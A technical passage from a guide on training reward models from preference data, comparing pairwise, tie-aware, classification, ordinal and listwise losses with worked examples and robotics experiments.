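*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) explains that if judges follow the Davidson model, the decided pairs still follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Dropping ties then wastes data without distorting the gap. If judges follow Rao–Kupper, dropping ties exaggerates the gap. The wasted data can still matter, as with the bulleted answers, where only 20 pairs are decided and chance has a large effect on the estimate. A Davidson model with δ = 1, fitted to all 100 pairs, would put the gap at 0.30 instead of 1.10.

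Labelling ties 0.5 shrinks the gap under either model but keeps the right order. Firth and colleagues show that the Davidson model counts a tie as half a win. In a tournament where every item meets every other equally often, the model ranks items in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. A label of 0.5 is therefore usually good enough for best-of-n selection.

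Many datasets have no ties because the annotators had to choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that if judges follow the Rao–Kupper model and toss a coin when they see a tie, training with the logistic loss produces gaps that are too small. On average, coin tosses have the same effect as labels of 0.5, but with more noise. The error in the gap is at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), where θ = e^a. In the table's example, this bound is 0.22. Liu, Ge and Zhu propose correcting for the error during training, in effect with a margin that varies with the gap.

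Some forced choices reflect a real preference, however. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators who couldn't declare a tie still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating. A correction that treats those choices as random would make the gaps too large. Liu, Ge and Zhu found that modelling ties worked better than the ordinary loss, but their tie labels came from language models, and they name the lack of human-labelled data as their main limitation.

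### Treating the winner and loser as separate examples

Sun and colleagues tested a simpler method that doesn't train on pairs at all. Each comparison becomes two examples for an ordinary classifier, with the label "win" for the preferred response and "loss" for the rejected one. The loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w)) − log σ(−r(x, y_l)),

and the score is the classifier's log odds that the response will win. Any standard classifier will do, including methods based on decision trees.

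Their simulations varied the judge's ability so that between 5% and 38% of 40,000 labels were wrong. The Bradley–Terry scorers did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% were wrong. The classifiers lost less accuracy as errors increased, and at the standard noise level they did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. More than 10% of human labels are probably wrong. If two labellers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers implies that each is wrong about 16% of the time. However, gold scorers supplied all the labels in these simulations, as in the cross-prompt tests.

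The drawback is that features shared by two responses to the same prompt no longer cancel. With separate examples, a feature of the prompt gets a push of 1 − σ(r_w) − σ(r_l), which is zero only if the two scores are exact opposites. If the winner scores 5 and the loser 3, the scorer has ranked them correctly by a comfortable margin, but the classification loss still pushes the loser's score down with a force of 0.953 because the scorer predicted that this response would win.

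Suppose the winning answer to a hard question has three factual errors and the losing answer has five, while the winning answer to an easy question has none and the losing answer has one. With the logistic loss, the model only has to learn that the answer with fewer errors wins in each pair. The classifier has to learn how difficult each question is, because it must label an answer with three errors as a winner and an answer with one error as a loser.

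This also affects what the scores mean. Sun and colleagues prove that if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, a response's log odds of winning are at least its true score minus a constant that depends on its opponents. The constant is the same for every response when opponents come from the whole dataset, but it differs between prompts when opponents answer the same prompt. The score then mainly measures how a response compares with others to that prompt, so the classification loss is a more natural fit for comparisons across prompts. Even so, the classifiers did well with same-prompt pairs in these simulations, so losing the cancellation can't have hurt their performance much there.

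### Learning a distribution of ratings

A recent alternative replaces the single score with a distribution. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a language model reads one response and gives a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that the preferred response wins is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other's:

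P(y_w beats y_l) = Σ_s p_w(s) · Σ_(t<s) p_l(t).

For example, suppose the ratings run from 1 to 3, the preferred response has probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the rejected one has 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The preferred response wins with probability 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.60, the rejected one wins with probability 0.12, and the two tie with probability 0.28. Training minimises −log 0.60, so it treats the chance of a tie as an error. A developer with tie labels could instead train on the tie probability.

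The spread of the distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and a distribution with two peaks can represent judges who disagree. The scores are also bounded. But pairs alone don't determine where on the scale a response belongs, since the loss is already zero when the model is certain that one response gets a 5 and the other a 4.

To anchor the scale, the developers label some of the pairs "good", "normal" or "bad" and train the model to put its probability in the matching part of the scale. A target that required only the matching part would not push the model to separate the responses further, so they reshape the target to reward ratings nearer the ends. Compared with training on preferences alone, adding these labels changed the average on four benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on model size. When RewardBench was excluded because of known contamination, the labels raised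 the average by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

The 32-billion-parameter version trained on preferences alone averaged 74.2, compared with 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model from DeepSeek's experiments. The two started from different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The 32-billion-parameter model scored higher on two of the four benchmarks, and the Bradley–Terry model scored higher on the other two.

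### Choosing by the labels available

The choice depends mainly on what the judges recorded:

- **One choice per pair, with no grades.** Use the logistic loss. A label of about 0.99 or a weak penalty on score size keeps the gaps from growing indefinitely.
- **Several independent judgements per pair.** Use soft labels equal to the share of judges who preferred each response. The gap then keeps its meaning as log odds.
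- **Grades of strength.** Use the scaled loss if only the order of responses matters. If the gaps will be read as probabilities, use soft labels, after measuring how often new judges agree with each grade.
- **Ties.** Keep them with a label of 0.5. If they are common and the size of the gap matters, fit both tie models and keep the one that better predicts wins and ties on prompts it hasn't seen.
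- **Quality levels as well as preferences.** Consider the ordinal probabilistic model, or regression on ratings (see "What scores mean between prompts").
- **Good and bad examples that don't form pairs.** Use the classification loss. It is also worth trying on pairs if the labels are very noisy.

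## Listwise losses and how they relate to pairs

A listwise loss uses three or more scores in one formula, so a developer who has a ranking of several responses doesn't have to split it into pairs. Most of these losses come from search, where an engine ranks documents for a query. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applied them to language models by treating the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents. In the paper's main experiments, a separate reward model labelled the responses and the losses trained the language model directly, but the formulas work for any set of scores.

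### Four losses and the labels they need

The simplest label is the labeller's favourite among K responses. If the scores are s₁ to s_K and the favourite is response b, the softmax loss is

loss = −log( e^(s_b) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)) ).

The fraction is the favourite's share of the total strength. With two responses, it is the Bradley–Terry formula. Ziegler and colleagues used this loss with four responses and found the label fairly noisy. On sentiment and one of the summarization tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The hired labellers agreed with the researchers 38% and 46% of the time, respectively. The label also doesn't rank the other three responses.

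A full ranking suits the Plackett–Luce loss. The model assumes that the judge picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on, each time with softmax probabilities. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these picks. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss is

loss = Σ_(k=1 to K−1) [ log(e^(s_k) + … + e^(s_K)) − s_k ].

The search literature calls this loss ListMLE. It uses only the order of the responses, as pairs do.

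ListNet needs a number ψ_k for each response, such as a rating. In the version that Liu, Qin and colleagues give, each number is divided by the total to make a target share t_k, and

loss = −Σ_k t_k log( e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)) ).

The loss is lowest when the softmax shares equal the targets, which makes the gap between two scores log(ψ_i/ψ_j). The starting point of the rating scale therefore matters. Ratings of 2 and 1 give a target gap of 0.69, but if the scale starts at 0 instead of 1, the same two ratings become 1 and 0 and the target gap is infinite. A safer choice for ψ_k is the share of judges who picked response k as the best. The ListNet loss then equals the softmax loss averaged over the judges.

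LambdaLoss, which builds on an earlier method called LambdaRank, also needs a number for each response. It multiplies the logistic loss for each pair by a weight:

loss = Σ_(ψ_i > ψ_j) Δ_ij · (−log σ(s_i − s_j)),

Δ_ij = |2^(ψ_i) − 2^(ψ_j)| · |1/log₂(1 + τ_i) − 1/log₂(1 + τ_j)|.

Here τ_i is the position of response i in the list sorted by current score. The weight measures how much a standard search-quality metric would change if the two responses swapped places. For the same two labels, swapping first and second place counts 26 times as much as swapping eighth and ninth. Because the weight depends on where the other responses rank, LambdaLoss counts as listwise even though its formula is a sum over pairs.

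Liu, Qin and colleagues give an example with two lists of three responses. The labels are 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 in the first list and 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 in the second. Plackett–Luce and ordinary pairwise losses treat the two lists the same. ListNet's target gap between the scores of the best and worst responses is 4.60 in the first list and 0.04 in the second. LambdaLoss gives the best–worst pair 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second, if the scorer ranks the two responses in the same positions in both lists.

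### One ranking under each loss

Suppose a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, and the scorer gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. Under Plackett–Luce, the labeller picks A from the three with probability e² / (e² + e + 1) = 0.665, and then B over C with probability 0.731. The ranking has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, so the loss is −log 0.486 = 0.721.

Splitting the ranking gives three pairs. A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.731 each, and A beats C with probability 0.881. The pairs' losses are 0.313, 0.313 and 0.127, which add up to 0.753.

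The table gives the push on each score, which is the gradient with its sign reversed. ListNet and LambdaLoss use labels of 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Loss | Value | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on the best | 0.408 | 0.335 | −0.245 | −0.090 |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.721 | 0.335 | 0.024 | −0.359 |
| ListNet | 0.741 | 0.001 | 0.089 | −0.090 |
| LambdaLoss | 0.148 | 0.118 | −0.044 | −0.074 |
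| Three pairs, summed | 0.753 | 0.388 | 0.000 | −0.388 |

With pairs, the pushes on B cancel because B beats C and loses to A across equal gaps. B's win over C has the same effect under Plackett–Luce, pushing B up and C down by 0.269. The two loss functions differ in how they treat A's success. The pairwise loss treats it as two wins, which push B down by 0.269 and C by 0.119. Plackett–Luce treats it as one pick from three, which pushes B and C down by their chances of being that pick, 0.245 and 0.090. B therefore gets a small net upward push, and the pushes on A and C are weaker than with pairs.

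The softmax loss on the best response lowers B's score more than C's, because B currently scores higher than C. The label contains no evidence that B is better than C, so the scorer has to learn that from other comparisons.

Plackett–Luce and pairwise losses differ more on longer lists. If four responses start with equal scores, the six pairs push the scores by 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, from best to worst. Plackett–Luce pushes them by 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. The worst response gets a stronger push than the best because the judge passed over it three times, each time with fewer responses left. With nine responses, the push is −1.83 on the worst and 0.89 on the best. A developer who cares most about the top of the list might therefore prefer LambdaLoss or stop the Plackett–Luce sum after the first few picks.

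### The prompt offset stays free

None of these losses learns an absolute scale of quality, even though they use a whole list. The pushes in every row of the table add up to zero, so raising or lowering all three scores by the same amount doesn't change the loss.

Adding a constant c to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^c, which cancels. Fang and colleagues describe this invariance as a property of both the Bradley–Terry and the Plackett–Luce models. LambdaLoss is also invariant, because it depends only on score gaps and positions.

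ListNet also trains only on relative values, even when its labels are absolute ratings. It divides the ratings by their total, so labels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 produce the same targets as labels of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A prompt with three good responses can therefore have the same training targets as a prompt with three poor ones.

Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scorer to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across prompts. This keeps the overall scale steady during training, but it applies the same shift to every prompt, so it doesn't determine how one prompt's scores should compare with another's. Setting that comparison requires either a loss on individual scores, such as the squared error (ψ_k − s_k)², which Liu, Qin and colleagues also tested, or evidence that links prompts (see "What scores mean between prompts").

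### What the full likelihood gains

The pairwise loss treats pairs from one ranking as separate judgements. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) explains that this is valid for each pair on its own, because the order of any two responses in a Plackett–Luce ranking follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Splitting the ranking discards the dependence between its pairs.

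In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a network, and that judges rank K responses according to the Plackett–Luce model. They compare two ways of estimating the weights. One maximises the probability of the full rankings, and the other splits the rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did.

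Both estimates converge on the true weights. With n rankings, the error of the pairwise estimate is at most on the order of √(d/n), measured in the directions that the data cover, so four times as many rankings halve the bound. The bound for the full likelihood also shrinks as 1/√n, but it has an extra factor of K², or 81 for nine responses. Zhu and colleagues think this factor comes from a loose proof rather than a real disadvantage of the full likelihood.

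With large samples, the errors of both estimates approach Gaussian distributions, and the full likelihood has the smaller variance because maximum likelihood makes the most efficient use of the data when its model is correct. Zhu and colleagues also ran simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings. As the number of rankings grew, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four.

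The theorem doesn't state the size of the gain, but its variance formulas give a simple answer when all the responses are equally good:

| Responses per ranking | Efficiency of equally weighted pairs relative to the full likelihood |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 96% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 9 | 88% |

Splitting rankings of nine responses into pairs loses the information in about one ranking in eight. The efficiency stays above 75% however long the list is, and differences in quality don't necessarily change it much. It is 95% for the scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the worked example, with only their overall scale unknown. People are unlikely to be asked to rank very long lists, since Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask for preferences among no more than seven options.

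The theorem therefore favors the full likelihood, but a developer who uses pairs could make up the difference by collecting about a seventh more rankings of nine. The theorem also assumes fixed features, whereas most developers retrain the whole network (for measured differences, see "Experiments comparing pairwise and listwise training").

More efficient estimation also doesn't ensure a good choice of response. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated score falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, at any sample size. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty fixes this by lowering the scores of responses unlike those in the training data. Their example uses pairs, but the problem also occurs with longer rankings under either estimate.

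### Which ways of splitting a ranking are safe

A developer might want to keep only some of the pairs. "How many responses to collect per prompt, and which to pair" showed that choosing them by rank can distort the scores. A statistical method is consistent if its estimates approach the true values as data accumulate. Work on splitting rankings into pairs, known as rank breaking, gives a precise rule for when keeping only some of the pairs is consistent.

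If the judge picks either A or B while both are still available, the odds that the pick is A are e^(s_A) to e^(s_B), whatever else is on the list. Comparing the picked response with every response below it therefore gives the right odds. Keeping only some of these comparisons based on the loser's final position gives the wrong odds, because that position depends on later picks.

Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, classified the common ways of splitting complete rankings. For nine responses they are:

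| Pairs kept | Number of pairs | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36 | Yes |
| The best against each of the others | 8 | Yes |
| Each of the top three against everything below it | 21 | Yes |
| The bottom three against one another | 3 | Yes |
| Neighbours in the ranking | 8 | Only if all responses are equally good |

Keeping only the neighbouring pairs from each ranking can distort the fitted scores, even though the other pairs follow from them if the labeller is consistent. For example, if labellers repeatedly rank three responses whose true scores are 2, 1 and 0, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the neighbouring pairs orders the responses correctly but puts the gap between the best and worst at 1.60 instead of 2.

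Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, prove the exact condition for methods that, like the pairwise loss, maximise the likelihood of the pairs. A position's comparisons with all the positions below it must have equal weight, though that weight can differ between positions and can be zero. A developer can also weight a pair according to which two responses it contains, provided the weight is the same whichever wins.

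This condition has several practical consequences:

- **Disjoint pairs.** "Putting comparisons into training batches" suggested dividing a ranking into pairs that share no responses. This is safe if the division is random. Pairing first with second, third with fourth, and so on keeps only neighbours.
- **LambdaLoss.** If its labels come from positions in a single ranking, the label factor gives the best–worst pair more weight than the pair of best and second best. In the worked example the factors are 1 and 0.59. This breaks the condition and tends to exaggerate the gaps.
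- **Weighted pairs.** Multiplying each pair's loss by 2/m, where m is the number of responses still available when the judge picked the winner, satisfies the condition. When all scores are equal, it gives exactly the Plackett–Luce pushes, so it recovers the lost efficiency in that case.

In simulations with ten items, Zhao and Xia improved on an existing consistent split by giving more weight to pairs with close scores, dividing each pair's weight by the estimated gap plus 4. A method closer to the full likelihood was still more accurate, though slower. Speed was a main reason for developing rank breaking, but it is a weak argument for using pairs to train a scorer, because running the network on nine long responses takes far more computation than calculating either loss.

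The rule also depends on the form of the judges' errors. The Plackett–Luce model is equivalent to adding a random error from a slightly lopsided Gumbel distribution to each response's quality and sorting the results. Zhao and Xia prove that if the errors are Gaussian instead, the only consistent split keeps all the pairs with equal weight and uses the matching Gaussian formula for each pair. Keeping all pairs with equal weight is therefore the safest default when a developer doesn't know which model fits the judges.

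### Partial rankings and ties

A labeller given nine responses might rank only the top three. The Plackett–Luce loss handles this exactly, since the sum can stop after the third pick. The unranked responses still appear in the denominators, so training lowers their scores. The pairwise equivalent is the set of 21 pairs in the table above.

A label's probability is harder to calculate when the labeller names only the worst of nine responses. The other eight could be in any of 8! = 40,320 orders, and the direct calculation adds up the probabilities of all of them. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, explain that developers often avoid such sums by training on every pair whose order the label determines, and that this can produce estimates that stay wrong even with unlimited data. For example, if three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0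 and labellers name only the worst, the estimated gaps between adjacent scores are 1.52 and 1.05 instead of 1 and 1.

Khetan and Oh's solution uses what they call separators. A separator is a response that the label places above or below every other response, with at least one below it. Suppose the labeller names the best of six responses, then the next three in no particular order, then the fifth and the sixth. This label gives the order of 12 pairs. The separators are the best response and the fifth, so the consistent method keeps six pairs: the best against each of the others, and the fifth against the sixth. It drops the six pairs in which the three unordered responses beat the last two, because using those wins without the missing comparisons among the three would bias the scores.

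The result assumes that the developer decides in advance which positions the labeller will fill in. It doesn't cover a labeller who leaves two responses unordered because they seem equally good. The training procedure in "Putting comparisons into training batches" uses every decided pair, which is reasonable if only the order of the scores matters. If the gaps between scores matter too, asking for a complete ranking or a ranking of the top few is better than asking for the best and worst.

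How to treat a tie depends on what the labeller meant. If the labeller put C last without comparing A with B, the label's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the two possible orders of A and B, which in the worked example is 0.486 + 0.216 = 0.702. If the labeller judged A and B equally good, the tie is a separate outcome from either order.

Firth and colleagues extend the Davidson model of ties to longer lists for this purpose. Each pick can now have one winner or several, and the probability that a set T of t responses wins is proportional to

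δ_t · e^(average score of the responses in T),

where δ₁ = 1 and the other δ values, fitted during training, control how common ties of each size are. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and every δ equal to 1, A wins alone 33% of the time, A and B tie for first 20% of the time, and all three tie 12% of the time. The first pick has 2^K − 1 possible outcomes, which is 7 for three responses and 511 for nine. A three-way tie counts as a third of a win for each response. Like the other models, this one leaves the prompt offset free.

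The search losses accept ties more directly. When two responses have equal labels, ListNet pulls their scores together, while LambdaLoss leaves the pair out of the loss. Ordinary Plackett–Luce training needs a strict order, and Liu, Qin and colleagues criticise it for forcing one on tied responses.

### Near-duplicates and Luce's choice axiom

The efficiency of the full likelihood and the rules for splitting under Plackett–Luce depend on Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on which other options are available. Fang and colleagues note that critics often find a closely related principle too restrictive, and they mention a standard counterexample, the red bus–blue bus problem. If a commuter is equally likely to travel by car or by red bus, painting half the buses blue shouldn't reduce the car's share from a half to a third.

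Near-duplicate responses cause the same problem. Suppose half of all judges prefer a detailed answer, A, and half prefer a brief one, B. The developer then adds A′, a copy of A with a few words changed. Judges who prefer detail rank A and A′ above B in random order, so A and A′ each come first for a quarter of all judges. The other half still put B first. The axiom requires A and B to stay equally likely to come first, which would give each of the three responses a third of the first places.

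Training on these rankings gives different results with different losses:

| Loss | B's score minus A's | Implied chance that B beats A |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax on the best | 0.69 | 67% |
| Plackett–Luce | −0.25 | 44% |
| All pairs | 0 | 50% |

Only training on pairs scores B correctly, because B still beats A in half of the rankings. The softmax loss overrates B because A and A′ split the first-place rankings from judges who prefer detailed answers. Plackett–Luce underrates B because B comes last whenever it isn't first, and the loss strongly lowers the score of the last-place response. Training on pairs would also score B incorrectly if the extra response changed how judges ranked A against B, but here it changes only how often each comes first.

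There is some evidence that real rankings depart from the Plackett–Luce model. Azari Soufiani and colleagues fitted the model to people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, using both the full likelihood and a method based on all pairs. On simulated Plackett–Luce data, the two methods were about equally accurate by one measure. On the sushi data, the full likelihood converged faster to the benchmark, which was the full-likelihood estimate from all 5,000 rankings. The researchers didn't expect the pairwise method to reach the same estimate, because the model fits these data poorly.

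Near-duplicates are probably more common among chatbot responses than among kinds of sushi, especially if one model wrote the whole list. Saving one ranking in eight seems a small gain next to errors like those in the table, so weighting all pairs equally is the better starting point for most scorers. Plackett–Luce is more attractive when the lists are long and the responses clearly differ. Before using it, a developer should remove near-duplicates and have judges compare some pairs both alone and within a list. If the win rates differ between the two settings, the axiom doesn't hold for those judges. When the labels record only the favourite, training on pairs of the favourite and each other response would also overrate B, so removing duplicates matters whichever loss the developer chooses.

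## Experiments comparing pairwise and listwise training

If a developer switches from collecting pairwise comparisons to collecting rankings of five responses, and the new reward model is better, there are three possible reasons. Each query now yields ten ordered pairs instead of one. The judge sees five responses at once, which could make the judgements more consistent or more careless. The developer may also have switched from a pairwise loss to Plackett–Luce. Only the third reason supports using a listwise loss, because a developer can keep any benefit from the first two by splitting the rankings into pairs and training with a pairwise loss.

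*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) conflates these reasons. It argues for listwise training partly on the grounds that a ranking contains many comparisons and saves annotators time, but a pairwise loss trained on the same rankings has both advantages. It also claims that listwise models learn an absolute reward scale. They don't, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

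Controlled comparisons are few, and the most useful ones come from robotics.

### Plackett–Luce against all pairs

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) is the study closest to this question. A simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that reads images and text, ranked sets of three, four or five images of the scene by how close each was to the goal. A small image network trained on those rankings then supplied the arm's rewards.

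Each run lasted 200 rounds of 500 steps. In the first 18 rounds the arm explored without any feedback, to fill a store of images. In each of the other 182, the program drew four random groups of images from the store, had the judge rank them, retrained the scorer on all the rankings so far and updated the arm's behaviour. A run therefore collected about 728 rankings. In one condition the scorer learned from them with the Plackett–Luce loss, and in the other with the Bradley–Terry loss on all the implied pairs. Katkuri and colleagues ran every condition five times with different random seeds, and tested each trained arm on 20 attempts:

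| Task | Images per ranking | Success with Plackett–Luce | Success with all pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% | 0.436 |
| Drawer | 4 | 86% | 84% | 0.883 |
| Drawer | 5 | 81% | 89% | 0.607 |
| Door | 3 | 40% | 44% | 0.836 |
| Door | 4 | 48% | 52% | 0.839 |
| Door | 5 | 54% | 47% | 0.830 |
| Button | 3 | 22% | 36% | 0.307 |
| Button | 4 | 41% | 45% | 0.845 |
| Button | 5 | 26% | 7% | 0.045 |

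Training on pairs had the higher average in six of the nine rows. Plackett–Luce did better in the only row with a p-value below 0.05, and that p-value rises to 0.405 after correction for the nine tests. Katkuri and colleagues still read that row as a sign that keeping the whole ranking can help, but it is weak evidence. Success with pairs fell from 45% to 7% when each ranking had five images instead of four, which looks more like a training problem than the modest loss of efficiency that theory predicts for splitting a ranking into pairs.

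Training on pairs did better by an average of 1.7 percentage points across the 45 matched runs. The 95% confidence interval is about ±11 points, even if the runs are treated as independent, so the experiment is consistent with no difference or with a fairly large one in either direction.

The two conditions used the same kind and number of rankings, but the rankings themselves differed, because once the two scorers gave different rewards, the arms behaved differently and filled their stores with different images. A lucky start could therefore improve the rest of a run, which may be why results varied so much between seeds. On one door condition, five runs with the same settings had success rates of 0%, 10%, 25%, 100% and 100%.

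The number of updates may also have differed. The scorer trained in batches of 40 for up to 25 epochs, but the paper doesn't specify whether a batch held 40 rankings or 40 pairs. If it held 40 pairs when rankings of five images were split into pairs, and 40 rankings under Plackett–Luce, the pairwise condition had ten times as many updates per epoch. Each image would also have appeared in four different pairs, the arrangement that made InstructGPT's reward model overfit. The program held out 20% of the data to decide when to stop training. If it held out individual pairs, images from the training set would also have appeared in the held-out set, and the overfitting could have gone undetected.

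The drawer task doesn't separate good scorers very well. An arm trained on the simulator's true rewards succeeded 86% of the time, no more often than arms trained on several of the learned scorers. The door and button tasks can show larger differences between scorers. Training on the true rewards gave success rates of 100% on the door and 88% on the button.

Katkuri and colleagues also cite two theoretical studies with differing results. Lee, Yi and Oh found that splitting rankings into Bradley–Terry pairs worked better in practice than Plackett–Luce on the same feedback and needed less computation. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that Plackett–Luce is less sensitive to small changes when preferences are nearly certain.

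### A listwise loss with fixed spacing

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the feedback loop by working from a fixed collection of robot recordings. Their method, LiRE, builds a ranked list by inserting one short clip at a time. A simulated judge, which knows the true rewards, compares the new clip with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on until the clip has a place. Clips with similar rewards share a rank. The researchers then trained scorers on such lists with either a pairwise or a listwise loss, and trained robots on the resulting rewards, with six seeds per task:

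| Task | Listwise, 500 judgements | Pairwise, 500 judgements | Listwise, 1,000 judgements | Pairwise, 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button from above | 53.1% | 67.2% | 55.7% | 83.1% |
| Close box | 55.1% | 51.5% | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| Turn dial | 63.9% | 79.1% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Sweep | 99.5% | 77.5% | 99.1% | 75.9% |
| Press button behind wall | 17.7% | 79.1% | 23.9% | 81.5% |
| Sweep into hole | 63.5% | 49.1% | 62.6% | 57.7% |
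| Open drawer | 98.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Pull lever | 84.5% | 95.7% | 83.8% | 99.5% |
| Average | 67.0% | 74.8% | 70.1% | 82.9% |

The pairwise loss did better on five tasks with 500 judgements and on six with 1,000. With 500 judgements, though, its lead comes almost entirely from the task with the button behind the wall. Without that task, the two losses average 74.0% and 74.2%. Robots trained on the true rewards succeeded at that task only 56% of the time, so a robot that beats them by 23 points isn't good evidence that its scorer was more accurate. With 1,000 judgements, the pairwise loss still leads by 6.4 points without that task, which is more convincing.

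Choi and colleagues also call pairwise training more stable than listwise training. Their results support this with 1,000 judgements, where pairwise results varied less on five of the eight tasks, but not with 500, where they varied more on six.

The listwise loss in this experiment was a form of ListNet, not Plackett–Luce. It needs a number for every clip, so the researchers assigned evenly spaced numbers according to rank. With four ranks, the loss is lowest when the scores are in the ratio 4:3:2:1, even if the top two clips are nearly equal and the bottom one is far worse. Pairwise comparisons don't impose any spacing. The result is therefore a good reason not to turn ranks into evenly spaced targets, but only indirect evidence about the Plackett–Luce likelihood.

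Another experiment by Choi and colleagues shows that training time can change which loss looks better. The usual Bradley–Terry formula raises e to each score. Choi and colleagues preferred to use the score itself as the strength, so that a response's chance of winning is its share of the two scores. After 300 epochs of pairwise training, the box-closing robot succeeded 51.5% of the time with their version and 22.7% with the usual one. After 5,000 epochs, it succeeded 76.6% of the time with their version and 83.1% with the usual one.

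### More labels from each query

Katkuri and colleagues also had the judge compare single pairs, with the same four queries per round. This gave 728 pairs per run, while the same number of four-image rankings implied 4,368. The extra pairs made little visible difference:

| What the judge compared | Pairs per run | Average success with Plackett–Luce | Average success with all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
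| Two images | 728 | – | 55% |
| Three images | 2,184 | 45% | 54% |
| Four images | 4,368 | 58% | 60% |
| Five images | 7,280 | 54% | 48% |

With two images, the two losses are identical, so the same result applies to both. An older pairwise method, which queries the judge twice for each pair, averaged 53%. The paper's summary emphasises that in each task at least one ranking size did about as well as the other methods or better. But this comparison favours Plackett–Luce, because its best result is chosen afterwards from three sizes, while the pairwise baseline has only one result.

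Extra queries seemed to help. On the drawer task with rankings of three, cutting queries from four per round to one lowered success from 74% to 49% with Plackett–Luce and from 83% to 55% with pairs. The 182 rankings collected at one query per round contain 546 pairs, not far short of the 728 separate pairs that gave 89% success. Pairs from separate queries may be more informative, as the effective sample size calculation in "How many responses to collect per prompt, and which to pair" suggests. With five seeds, though, the difference could also be luck.

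Changing which images went into each ranking had a larger effect than the choice of loss. On the drawer task, with one Plackett–Luce ranking of three images per round, random groups averaged 27% success over three seeds. Groups chosen to show different stages of progress gave 93%.

Choi and colleagues found a much larger benefit from ranking. With 500 judgements and a pairwise loss throughout, average success was 74.8% with ranked lists and 53.7% with independent pairs. The lists yielded more than 5,600 pairs from about 237 clips, while the independent pairs used 1,000 clips. On the lever task, success was 70% with independent pairs, 96% with lists built from 100 judgements each, and 99% with a single list built from all 500.

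The simulated judge helps explain the contrast. Its answers followed the true rewards, so nearly all the pairs implied by the lists were correct. An AI judge looking at five similar images makes mistakes, and one mistake can make several pairs wrong. The insertion method also chooses each comparison based on the last answer, so it ends up comparing clips of similar quality, and some of the gain may come from this better choice of comparisons.

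LiRE held up when the experimenters flipped some of the simulated answers. On the lever task, lists with 30% of the answers flipped still beat independent pairs with none flipped. One of the researchers also judged clips by hand, giving 200 answers for each method on a new version of the button task. The success rate was 91% with lists and 43% with independent pairs. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one person judging one task.

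In both studies, all the comparisons for a task had the same goal, much like a language dataset with a single prompt, so longer lists didn't reduce the variety of prompts. In training data for a chatbot's reward model, longer lists would reduce that variety unless the labelling budget grew.

### More context for the judge

At least for AI judges, the best evidence here favours comparing two responses at a time, even though seeing several together might help a judge apply one standard to all of them. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had language models compare texts by how strongly each supports a value such as benevolence. They fixed the number of texts per query multiplied by the number of queries at 30, so a text could take part in 15 queries with two texts each or six queries with five. The two-text queries gave an ordering that agreed better with an existing human-labelled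 dataset, even though the five-text queries implied four times as many pairs. Kim and colleagues used the two-text queries to build their database.

The two prompts differed in wording as well as length, so context may not explain the whole gap. But the finding fits earlier evidence that He and colleagues' AI judge did better rating one response at a time than comparing two. People may differ from AI judges because a person who ranks five answers can go back and reread them. Nobody seems to have measured whether the pairs implied by such a ranking are more or less reliable than pairs judged alone.

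Kim and colleagues reached a different conclusion for a later step, where the database already exists and the judge places one new text on its scale from −10 to 10. They compared Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models fitted to two-text queries with Plackett–Luce fitted to six-text queries. Plackett–Luce estimates stabilized substantially faster, and after three queries they were within one point of a reference based on windows of 30 texts.

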